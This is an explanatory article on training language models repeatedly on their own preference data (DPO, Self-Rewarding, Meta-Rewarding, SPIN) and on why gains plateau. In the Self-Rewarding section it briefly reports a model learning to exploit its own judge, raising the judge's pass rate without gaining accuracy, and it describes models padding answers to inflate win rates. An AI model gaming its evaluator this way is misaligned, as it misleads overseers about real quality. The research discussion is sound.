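# Repeated training of language models on their own preference data, and why gains stall when data are scarce

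## How a model is trained on its own preference data

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution it computes. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then adjust it so that it answers requests well. Much of this second phase, called post-training, uses human comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. These comparisons cost money, and those made by experts are very expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives this cost as one reason for letting models produce their own training data. The other is that human feedback may carry little information once a model matches its supervisors.

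In repeated training on self-generated preferences, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a rule ranks them without new human labels. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the higher-ranked ones, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. In most published runs, the gain per cycle shrinks within two to four cycles, and in some runs the model then gets worse.

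### One round

The unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked better (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). For example, a model asked "What is 17 × 3?" might answer "51" on one try and "41" on another. Marking "51" as chosen and "41" as rejected makes them a preference pair. They would still be a preference pair if the marks were swapped, and the training procedure could not detect the error.

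A round, which papers also call an iteration, is one cycle of generating answers, ranking them and training on the result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, write theirs out as an algorithm, and other loops follow much the same order:

1. Draw prompts from a pool.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
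3. Score the answers. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer; a tie usually yields no pair.
4. Freeze one copy of the current model as a point of comparison and train another copy on the pairs.
5. Put the trained copy in place of the current model and go back to the first step.

An ordinary preference dataset stays fixed, so it records the mistakes of whichever model wrote it, whereas a training loop collects new pairs that reflect the model's current habits. However, a good answer that the model never samples cannot enter a pair, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the usual training objective then provides no signal towards it. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem per attempt and the loop samples four answers, only about four such problems in a hundred will have a correct answer to choose.

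### The loss and its gradient

Most of these loops train with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The derivation starts from a standard goal in training on human feedback: make the expected reward $r$ as high as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The model that solves this problem gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

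$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but DPO does not need it. Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Fitting the language model to the recorded orders by maximum likelihood then gives, for one pair, the loss

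$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser"). $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity under the reference model, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and logarithms are natural. The margin $m$ is the difference between two scores of the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This score is called the implicit reward because the trained model and its reference together define a reward model, although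 DPO doesn't train a separate one.

Training averages the loss over all pairs and moves $\theta$ against its gradient, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It multiplies the term in brackets, which gives the direction towards making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

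Suppose a toy model gives "51" a probability of 0.20, "41" a probability of 0.10 and a third answer the remaining 0.70, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. The model has one adjustable score per answer, and its probabilities are the exponentiated scores after normalising. Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so both log ratios are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.693$ and the weight is ½. The bracket is +1 for the score of "51", −1 for that of "41" and 0 for the third. A step of size 10 therefore adds 10 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.5 to the first score and subtracts 0.5 from the second. After normalising, the probabilities are 0.302 for "51", 0.056 for "41" and 0.642 for the third answer. The two log ratios are now 0.413 and −0.587, which differ by exactly 1, so the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.644 and the weight is 0.475.

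The weight barely moved. For it to fall to 0.1, the margin has to reach 2.2. At this $\beta$, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one must then grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That is absurd for a two-digit answer but not for long ones, because small changes multiply across tokens. Two answers of 200 tokens reach that factor if each token of the chosen one becomes about 5.6 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5.3 per cent less likely.

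The loss also depends only on how much the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of "51" had fallen from 0.20 to 0.02 and that of "41" from 0.10 to 0.0037, the loss would still have been about 0.644, even though the model would almost never give the right answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a toy case in which the probabilities of both answers fall towards zero.

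In a loop, the reference model also changes from round to round. Chen and colleagues follow the usual practice of using the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference. Every pair therefore starts each round with weight ½, so if later rounds bring smaller gains, the cause is probably the pairs rather than weights reduced by earlier training. Changing the reference also means that $\beta$ limits drift only within a round. Older methods of training on human feedback keep the reference frozen throughout, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that this helps keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward. A loop with a moving reference has no such fixed tie to the original model.

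### What a useful pair needs

At the start of a round, every pair has the same weight, so pairs differ only in the bracketed term. In that term, the order of the answers and the distance between them matter.

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the bracket. In the toy case, the same step would have lowered "51" to 0.123 and raised "41" to 0.167, leaving the wrong answer more likely. Label accuracy is the share of pairs whose order agrees with the truth or with human raters. If pairs are otherwise alike, a label accuracy of $p$ leaves a net push of $2p - 1$ times the full one, which is half at 75 per cent, a fifth at 60 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because it treats errors as random. A ranking rule that favours long answers makes errors in the same direction, which add up instead of cancelling. Wrongly ordered pairs also come to have slightly more influence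 than correctly ordered ones as training proceeds, because they lose margin and gain weight while correctly ordered pairs gain margin and lose weight.

The distance between the answers matters because the bracket is a subtraction. Two identical answers have identical gradients, and the pair has no effect whatever its label. Nearly identical answers come close to that. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a shared opening cancels, and for "2+2=4" against "2+2=5" only the final digit contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give a general version:

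$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the direction shrinks towards zero and the update shrinks with it, provided $C$ does not grow in the meantime.

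Preference pairs with similar answers can give a weak training signal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) also links them to a worse problem, in which DPO takes probability away from the chosen answer and moves it to answers with the opposite meaning.

The kind of difference between the two responses in a pair also matters. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give the example of a programming task whose solution is to return the largest item in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest item differs from the solution in the main idea. A rejected program that returns the larger of zero and the largest item has the right main idea and fails only when every item is negative, so that pair teaches much less about finding a maximum.

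When one answer is good and the other is very bad, almost any rule ranks them correctly and the training signal is large. As a model's answers become more similar, they tend to become harder to rank and produce a smaller signal.

### Ranking without new human labels

The most general rule for choosing between a model's answers is to have the model score them. It receives a second prompt containing the request, one answer and a list of criteria, and its reply includes a mark. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses marks out of five. Methods that choose answers this way are called judge-based. They work on any kind of text, including essays, but a coarse scale produces many ties, and nothing outside the model checks the marks.

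Chen and colleagues rank by the implicit reward instead. After the toy step above, "51" has an implicit reward of 0.041, the third answer −0.009 and "41" −0.059. The third answer is still by far the most probable, but it ranks second because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's. A model compared with itself gives every answer a reward of zero, so the loop needs a model already trained with DPO on human preferences, together with its reference. In later rounds, the scores compare the latest model with the one before it. Implicit rewards also tend to be higher for long answers, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length, tuned so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average. They also mix some of the original human pairs back in.

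When questions have short final answers, a majority vote can replace an answer key. The model solves the same problem many times, and the most frequent final answer counts as right. If eight attempts give "51" five times, "41" twice and "54" once, the five attempts that gave "51" count as correct. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) builds preference pairs from the vote counts and gives zero weight to pairs whose two answers tie. *SeRL* (2025) uses the vote directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Its stated aim is to make a single answer as accurate as the majority answer from many attempts. The majority's accuracy is also the limit of the signal, because the vote rewards agreement. If five of the eight attempts had given "41", training would have reinforced "41" even if that answer was wrong.

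The remaining rule, used by SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), requires no scoring because a human-written answer is always the chosen one and the model's own answer is always the rejected one. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit that includes SPIN, notes that SPIN uses the same loss as DPO and that the reference model receives the trained weights after each round. SPIN counts as a self-play method because it is set up as a game between the model and its earlier self. It needs no new labels, but it does need a human answer for every prompt.

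### What can be scarce

A domain can be short of data in several ways, and a shortage of one kind often comes with plenty of another.

- Prompts. A clinic for a rare disease may have only a few dozen real patient questions on file. A model can write more in the same style, though these may stay close to the originals.
- Expert answers. A written opinion on a cross-border tax problem can take a specialist many hours, so a thousand of them is out of reach for most projects.
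- Reliable labels. Where quality is a matter of judgement, raters disagree. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that in Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, researchers and paid raters agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, when coin-tossing would give 50.
- Checkable outcomes. A sum has an answer key and a program has tests. Advice on how to handle a family quarrel has neither.
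- Relevant pretraining text. A company's in-house programming language may never have appeared on the public web, so a model starts with almost no knowledge of it.

Each ranking rule works around some of these shortages but still needs other kinds of data. A scoring prompt replaces labels but relies on the model's knowledge of the subject. A majority vote can replace the answer key if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. SPIN needs expert answers. Missing pretraining text is probably the hardest shortage to work around, because every rule except SPIN ranks answers using what the model already knows.

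### Measuring progress

Measuring whether a round improved the model requires prompts that were held out of training. The loop's own scores cannot establish this, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect majority-vote score.

For questions with a definite answer, the measure is accuracy. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Before training, the toy model has a pass@1 of 20 per cent on its single question and, if the samples are independent, a pass@4 of 59 per cent. A gap like this matters for a self-training loop because pass@k is how often the samples include a right answer for a ranking rule to find.

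Open-ended answers are compared using a win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Many of the published figures come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers. An evaluator based on the same model compares each pair of answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100, so a baseline compared with itself scores 50. Some papers compare two rounds of the same loop directly and count ties separately, in which case the two percentages do not add up to 100.

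Automatic evaluators favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by padding. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression. Dubois and colleagues fit the evaluator's preferences with a logistic function of the sum of three terms, which represent the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average chance of winning. Suppose that for some instruction the model and difficulty terms sum to −1 and the length term is 0.46. The fitted chance of winning is 37 per cent with the length term and 27 per cent without it, so length accounts for ten points. The correction is only partial, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that asking the same model for shorter or longer answers can still shift its length-controlled win rate by several points.

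A loop has reached a plateau when further rounds bring no gain on held-out measures, and it is degrading when further rounds lower its scores. A run that scores 20, 26, 28 and 28 over four rounds is on a plateau, and a fall to 24 in the fifth would be degradation. Small changes are weak evidence of either, because with 805 prompts and a win rate near 25 per cent, the standard error is about 1.5 points if each comparison counts as a plain win or loss. The result can also depend on the measure, since a model may keep improving in chat comparisons while its accuracy in arithmetic falls.

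## Self-Rewarding Language Models: three rounds with the model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, ran their judge-based loop on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Usually, a separate reward model scores the answers, and it stops learning once it has been trained on human comparisons. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that if the improving model also did the scoring, each round could supply better labels for the next. Their results partly support this, although the model's scoring improved much less than its answers did.

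### Seed data and the rubric

The loop started from two small sets of examples, both built from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. The first set had 3,200 English requests, each with a top-ranked human answer. The second had 1,630 examples of rating, each with a request, an answer, a short justification and a mark out of five. Open Assistant contains rankings but no marks or justifications, so a model trained on the first set generated both. The researchers kept ratings only where the marks put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with a mark of 4, the most common mark, because a large share of the answers had received it.

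The rating prompt has the model add up points, to a maximum of five. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the request and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth requires a clear, comprehensive answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth requires expert knowledge and a perfect fit to the request. Before any training on rating examples, the model using this prompt ordered 65.1 per cent of pairs of human answers the way people had, compared with only 26.6 per cent when it used another five-point prompt that described each mark as a separate quality level to choose from.

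None of the five points depends directly on whether an answer is correct. A well-organised solution to a sum could probably earn four points with the wrong total, which may partly explain why the method did little to improve the model's mathematics.

Supervised training on the human answers and filtered ratings produced the first model, M1. The paper counts this as iteration 1, but it used no preference pairs. M2 and M3 came from preference training, so the three iterations include only two rounds of preference training.

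### One prompt through the loop

A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, generated the new requests and stayed fixed throughout. For each one, its prompt contained eight sample requests, six from the seed data and two that it had generated earlier. Filters removed near-duplicates and requests with unsuitable lengths or keywords.

Suppose the new request is "How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?" M1 writes four answers. It then rates each one three times, because the ratings are also random samples and vary from one attempt to the next. The marks might come out like this:

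| Answer | Three marks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |

D becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one, while A and B go unused. Averaging three marks makes ties less common because averages can differ by as little as a third of a point instead of a whole point.

M1 generated 3,964 pairs in this way, and the researchers trained it on them with DPO to produce M2. M2 then generated 6,942 pairs, which they used to train M3. The model in training wrote and rated the answers in these pairs, but an outside model wrote the requests. To decide when to stop training, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used a second outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare its answers with those of the previous copy on 253 validation requests.

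The 1,630 rating examples greatly increased the number of pairs the loop produced. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model sometimes failed to follow the rating format, and it gave most responses a 4. The same number of requests then yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. That run still improved on its starting point but ended far behind the main one.

The gains also required rejected answers. When the researchers added 11,254 answers with a perfect mark of 5 to the supervised training data as examples to imitate, the resulting model did no better than the baseline, winning 29 per cent of comparisons and losing 30 per cent.

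### What the two rounds gained

The table gives the main results. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten, and GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
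| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The AlpacaEval win rate doubled, and the second round added almost as much as the first (5.1 points against 5.4). M3 finished above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard of the time. In direct comparisons on 256 other requests, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5 per cent and lost on 11.7 per cent, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7 per cent and lost on 12.5 per cent. The authors also judged answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and each later model had a larger advantage over the supervised baseline. Performance on chat requests was therefore still improving when the experiment ended.

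The answers also lengthened by 42 per cent in the first round and 64 per cent in the second. These win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the gain probably comes from padding. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor, but its contribution cannot be estimated from their results.

### Signs of a limit

The judge's agreement with people rose by 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. The rating examples had raised it from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent before the loop began. If label accuracy in the loop matched these figures, the net push from a set of otherwise similar pairs would have been 57 per cent of the full push with M1 as the judge and 63 per cent with M3. That is a small change for a method that relies on better judging to produce better training data. Label accuracy in the loop may have differed from these figures, because the test used human-written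 answers and the loop ranked the model's own.

The model also improved less in mathematics, code and reasoning. Its MT-Bench score for these subjects rose by 0.34 points over the two rounds, compared with 0.55 for the other categories. On AlpacaEval, it did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

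GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A drop that small on one benchmark could be chance, but scores fell in both rounds on seven of the paper's nine standard benchmarks. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as mostly maintained and note that their training requests had little to do with the skills tested. They add that several of the benchmarks score the model by which of the given endings it assigns the highest probability, which is far from what the training aimed at. This second point does not apply to GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

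Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to saturate in realistic use. They tried only one base model and one setting, and they left open whether a longer run would teach the model to exploit its own judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, has since produced such exploitation on GSM8K, where the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

### Training the judge as well

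Self-Rewarding trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that this makes the loop saturate quickly, and they added training for the judge. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and first trained it on the rating examples from the earlier paper. They then ran four rounds, each with 5,000 requests from the pool that Llama 2-Chat had written. The model gave seven answers to each request and rated every answer eleven times.

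To improve the judge, the model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares two ratings of the same answer:

1. For each request, the loop picks the answer whose eleven marks vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
2. The model reads two of its ratings for that answer, with their justifications, and decides which one follows the rubric more accurately. It does this twice with the order swapped, because models often favour whichever text comes first or second.
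3. A statistical fit turns the results of all these comparisons into an Elo score for each rating, as in chess.
4. The ratings with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the ordinary pairs of answers.

Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop selects answers, to counter the judge's preference for length. The loop chooses the shortest of the answers that score near the top and rejects the longest of those near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the top and bottom bands as a fraction of the range of scores. In the basil example the scores run from 3.33 to 4.67, so with $\rho = 0.3$ the top band starts at 4.27. Answers A and D both fall within it, and the loop chooses the shorter one.

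For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran Self-Rewarding on the same model with the same kind of length control. In the table, "Start" is the model after training on the rating examples. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of harder requests. The last two rows show agreement with human rankings of human-written answers.

| Measure (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
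| Length-controlled win rate, Self-Rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Judge agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Judge agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

Self-Rewarding gained 10 points on the length-controlled measure while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. This suggests that the gains in the original experiment also did not come only from longer answers. Only 0.6 of those points came in the fourth round, compared with 4.5 in the third. Meta-Rewarding gained another 4.0 points in its fourth round and showed no plateau on this measure. On Arena-Hard, the two methods never differ by more than about 2 points, which is roughly the margin of error on each score.

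It's less clear that a better judge caused the difference. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the two methods were 0.6 points apart after the third round. The large gap opened in the fourth round, when Meta-Rewarding trained only on pairs of answers. The two runs also used different length settings in that round, with $\rho = 0.4$ for Meta-Rewarding and $\rho = 0.1$ for Self-Rewarding. A Self-Rewarding run with $\rho = 0.3$ reached 35.8 per cent, so the length setting probably explains little of the gap, but there is only one run of each kind.

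Direct tests of the judge also gave mixed results. In one, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5 per cent of the Meta-Rewarding model's choices and 64.4 per cent of the Self-Rewarding model's. On pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked, the Meta-Rewarding model led by 57.4 to 53.0 per cent. Agreement with people peaked after the second round, then fell to slightly below its starting value. The preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written answers in the test. It also lists as a limitation that the judge improved little at assessing answers it had not written.

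Training the judge also made the meta-judge less reliable. When two ratings gave different marks, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher mark 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. DPO on those pairs raised the judge's average mark from 4.1 to more than 4.7. When almost every answer scores close to 5, the marks can hardly separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly preferred whichever rating came first, which Wu and colleagues say held back further improvement in the third round. Because the judge and the meta-judge are the same model, the meta-judge added no independent check on the model's biases.

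In later attempts to train judges on their own output, improvement also slowed or was small. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images. Its scores rose by an average of 10 per cent in the first round and by about 3 per cent in each later one. *J-Zero* (2026), which keeps updating the judge alongside the model that answers, raised the judge's accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 92.6 to 93.9 per cent over the whole run. The gain was largest on difficult comparisons, which matter most late in a loop because a strong model rarely writes an obviously bad answer.

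### Judging single steps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, addressed the weakness in mathematics. They argued that a single score for a long solution is unreliable and gives the model little information about which parts were good or bad. In their test, the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-4o with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

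Their loop therefore builds and judges a solution one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step, compares every pair of them and counts each candidate's wins. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six have the same number of wins, the loop discards the previous step and tries again from there. For 17 × 3, one candidate might be "10 × 3 + 7 × 3" and another "10 × 3 + 7". The second contains the error that would later lead to 37, and the model can catch it here by comparing the two. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of steps, taking the earlier steps as given.

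This loop needed far more help at the start than the original one. Zhang and colleagues used 28,889 mathematics problems, with worked solutions that OpenAI's o1 model had divided into steps, and about 4,200 examples of step comparisons. For each comparison, a separate model trained on labelled reasoning steps picked the better and worse step, and o1 wrote the judgement. The researchers kept an example only if the two agreed. Supervised training on this material produced M1, which then went through three rounds of preference training on 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models specialised in mathematics.

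| Average accuracy (%) | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72 billion parameters, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

Judging single steps gave better final results at both model sizes. Most of the gain came in the first round, which added 2.5 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. The next two rounds together added 1.9 and 1.2 points, even though they used more questions.

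The averages make the gains look more solid than they are, because two of the six benchmarks are short competition exams that count as much as the much larger benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40. For the 72-billion-parameter model, about four fifths of the rise from M1 to M4 comes from these two exams, where M4 solved eight more problems than M1. It gained only about one point each on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition-style problems. The drop in the last round for whole-answer judging at the same size is equally uncertain, since it comes from six problems on the same two exams. The smaller model's gains are somewhat more convincing, as its accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5 to 73.3 per cent.

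The judge's accuracy barely changed during the three rounds. On 500 held-out step comparisons, supervised training had raised the smaller model's accuracy from 57.2 to 92.8 per cent, and after the three rounds it was 92.2. The larger model went from 73.4 to 95.6 per cent with supervised training and was still at 95.6 after the last round. These figures measure agreement with o1 and the step-labelling model, so they can't show whether the judge became better than those models. Supervised training also accounts for most of the progress in solving problems, raising the smaller model's average by 15.2 points, against 4.4 from the three rounds that followed. Zhang and colleagues say that the quality of M1 directly affects how well the later rounds work.

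On MATH, the larger model's average number of steps per solution also fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step became 58 per cent longer. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the judge's preferences. If the trend continued, each comparison would cover more of the solution, and the method would gradually lose the detail that distinguishes it from judging whole answers.

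## SPIN: the model's answers set against human ones

A judge-based loop depends on how well the model can tell good answers from bad ones. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) avoids the problem of a weak or biased judge by always choosing the human answer over the model's own, but the human answers then limit how good the model can become. Zixiang Chen, Yihe Deng and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

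### Two players and one loss

The game has two players, both copies of the same language model. The opponent, which is the model from the previous round, generates answers meant to pass for human ones. The model in training is the main player and learns to tell these answers from human ones.

The main player starts out as a scoring function $f$, which should be high for human answers and low for the opponent's. The opponent then changes to maximize its average score under $f$, minus a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version. DPO starts from the same problem, with $f$ as the reward, so the exact solution is the same. Chen, Deng and colleagues restrict $f$ to the implicit reward, $f = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the previous round's model. Putting this into the solution gives $\pi_\theta$ itself, so training the main player also produces the next opponent, and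 each round needs only one training run.

For a human answer $y$ and a generated answer $y'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Since $\log(1+e^{-m})$ equals $-\log\sigma(m)$, this is the DPO loss with the human answer as $y_w$ and the generated one as $y_l$. Other convex, decreasing functions would also fit the theory. Chen, Deng and colleagues avoided a linear loss because it has no lower bound, so training could push the scores of generated answers towards minus infinity.

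Unlike an ordinary preference label, SPIN's label records where an answer came from, so it matches quality only as long as the human answers are better. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer says that it has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular. The model's first answer gave exact and probably invented percentages, including 55 per cent by car, and after one round it no longer gave any. If the model had known the right figures, SPIN would have trained it away from them in the same way.

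### The original run

Chen, Deng and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, which Hugging Face had made by training the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set of about 200,000 conversations. UltraChat's creators had generated the conversations with OpenAI's models, so the "human" answers were not written by people. A stronger model's output therefore set the limit on improvement, and the gains come partly from copying it.

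The first round used 50,000 pairs. Each later round combined 50,000 newly generated answers with the 50,000 from the round before, and every round made two passes over its data. The table gives scores on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Round 1 here is iteration 0 in the papers on SPIN.

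| Score (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

The gains shrink from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while MMLU ends slightly below its starting value. The loop still made better use of the data than supervised training, since one more supervised pass over UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23. Extra passes within the first round also did not match the second round, so fresh answers from the updated model contributed something.

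Chen, Deng and colleagues took the small last gain as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. That evidence is weakened because they also slowed the training. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for rounds 3 and 4, and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5.0 in round 4. Smaller steps would have produced smaller gains even if the model still had plenty to learn.

The model could still improve after SPIN. Ordinary DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 raised its average score from 63.16 to 64.05, and its TruthfulQA score rose by about 5 points. Training on the same pairs without SPIN gave an average of 61.31, so the two sources of data seem to complement each other.

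### Why the loop stops at the human data

SPIN's limit follows from its loss. For one prompt, let $s(y)$ be the implicit reward of answer $y$, so that the margin is $m = s(y) - s(y')$. Suppose the previous round's model already matches the distribution of human answers exactly.

1. The human answer $y$ and the generated answer $y'$ are now independent draws from one distribution. Their expected implicit rewards are therefore equal, and the expected margin is zero whatever the new parameters $\theta$ are.
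2. The loss function $\ell$ is convex. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell(m)] \ge \ell(\mathbb{E}[m]) = \ell(0) = 0.693$.
3. Before any update, the model equals its reference, so every margin is exactly zero and the loss is exactly 0.693.
4. No update can lower the loss, and its gradient is zero. The new model is the same as the old one.

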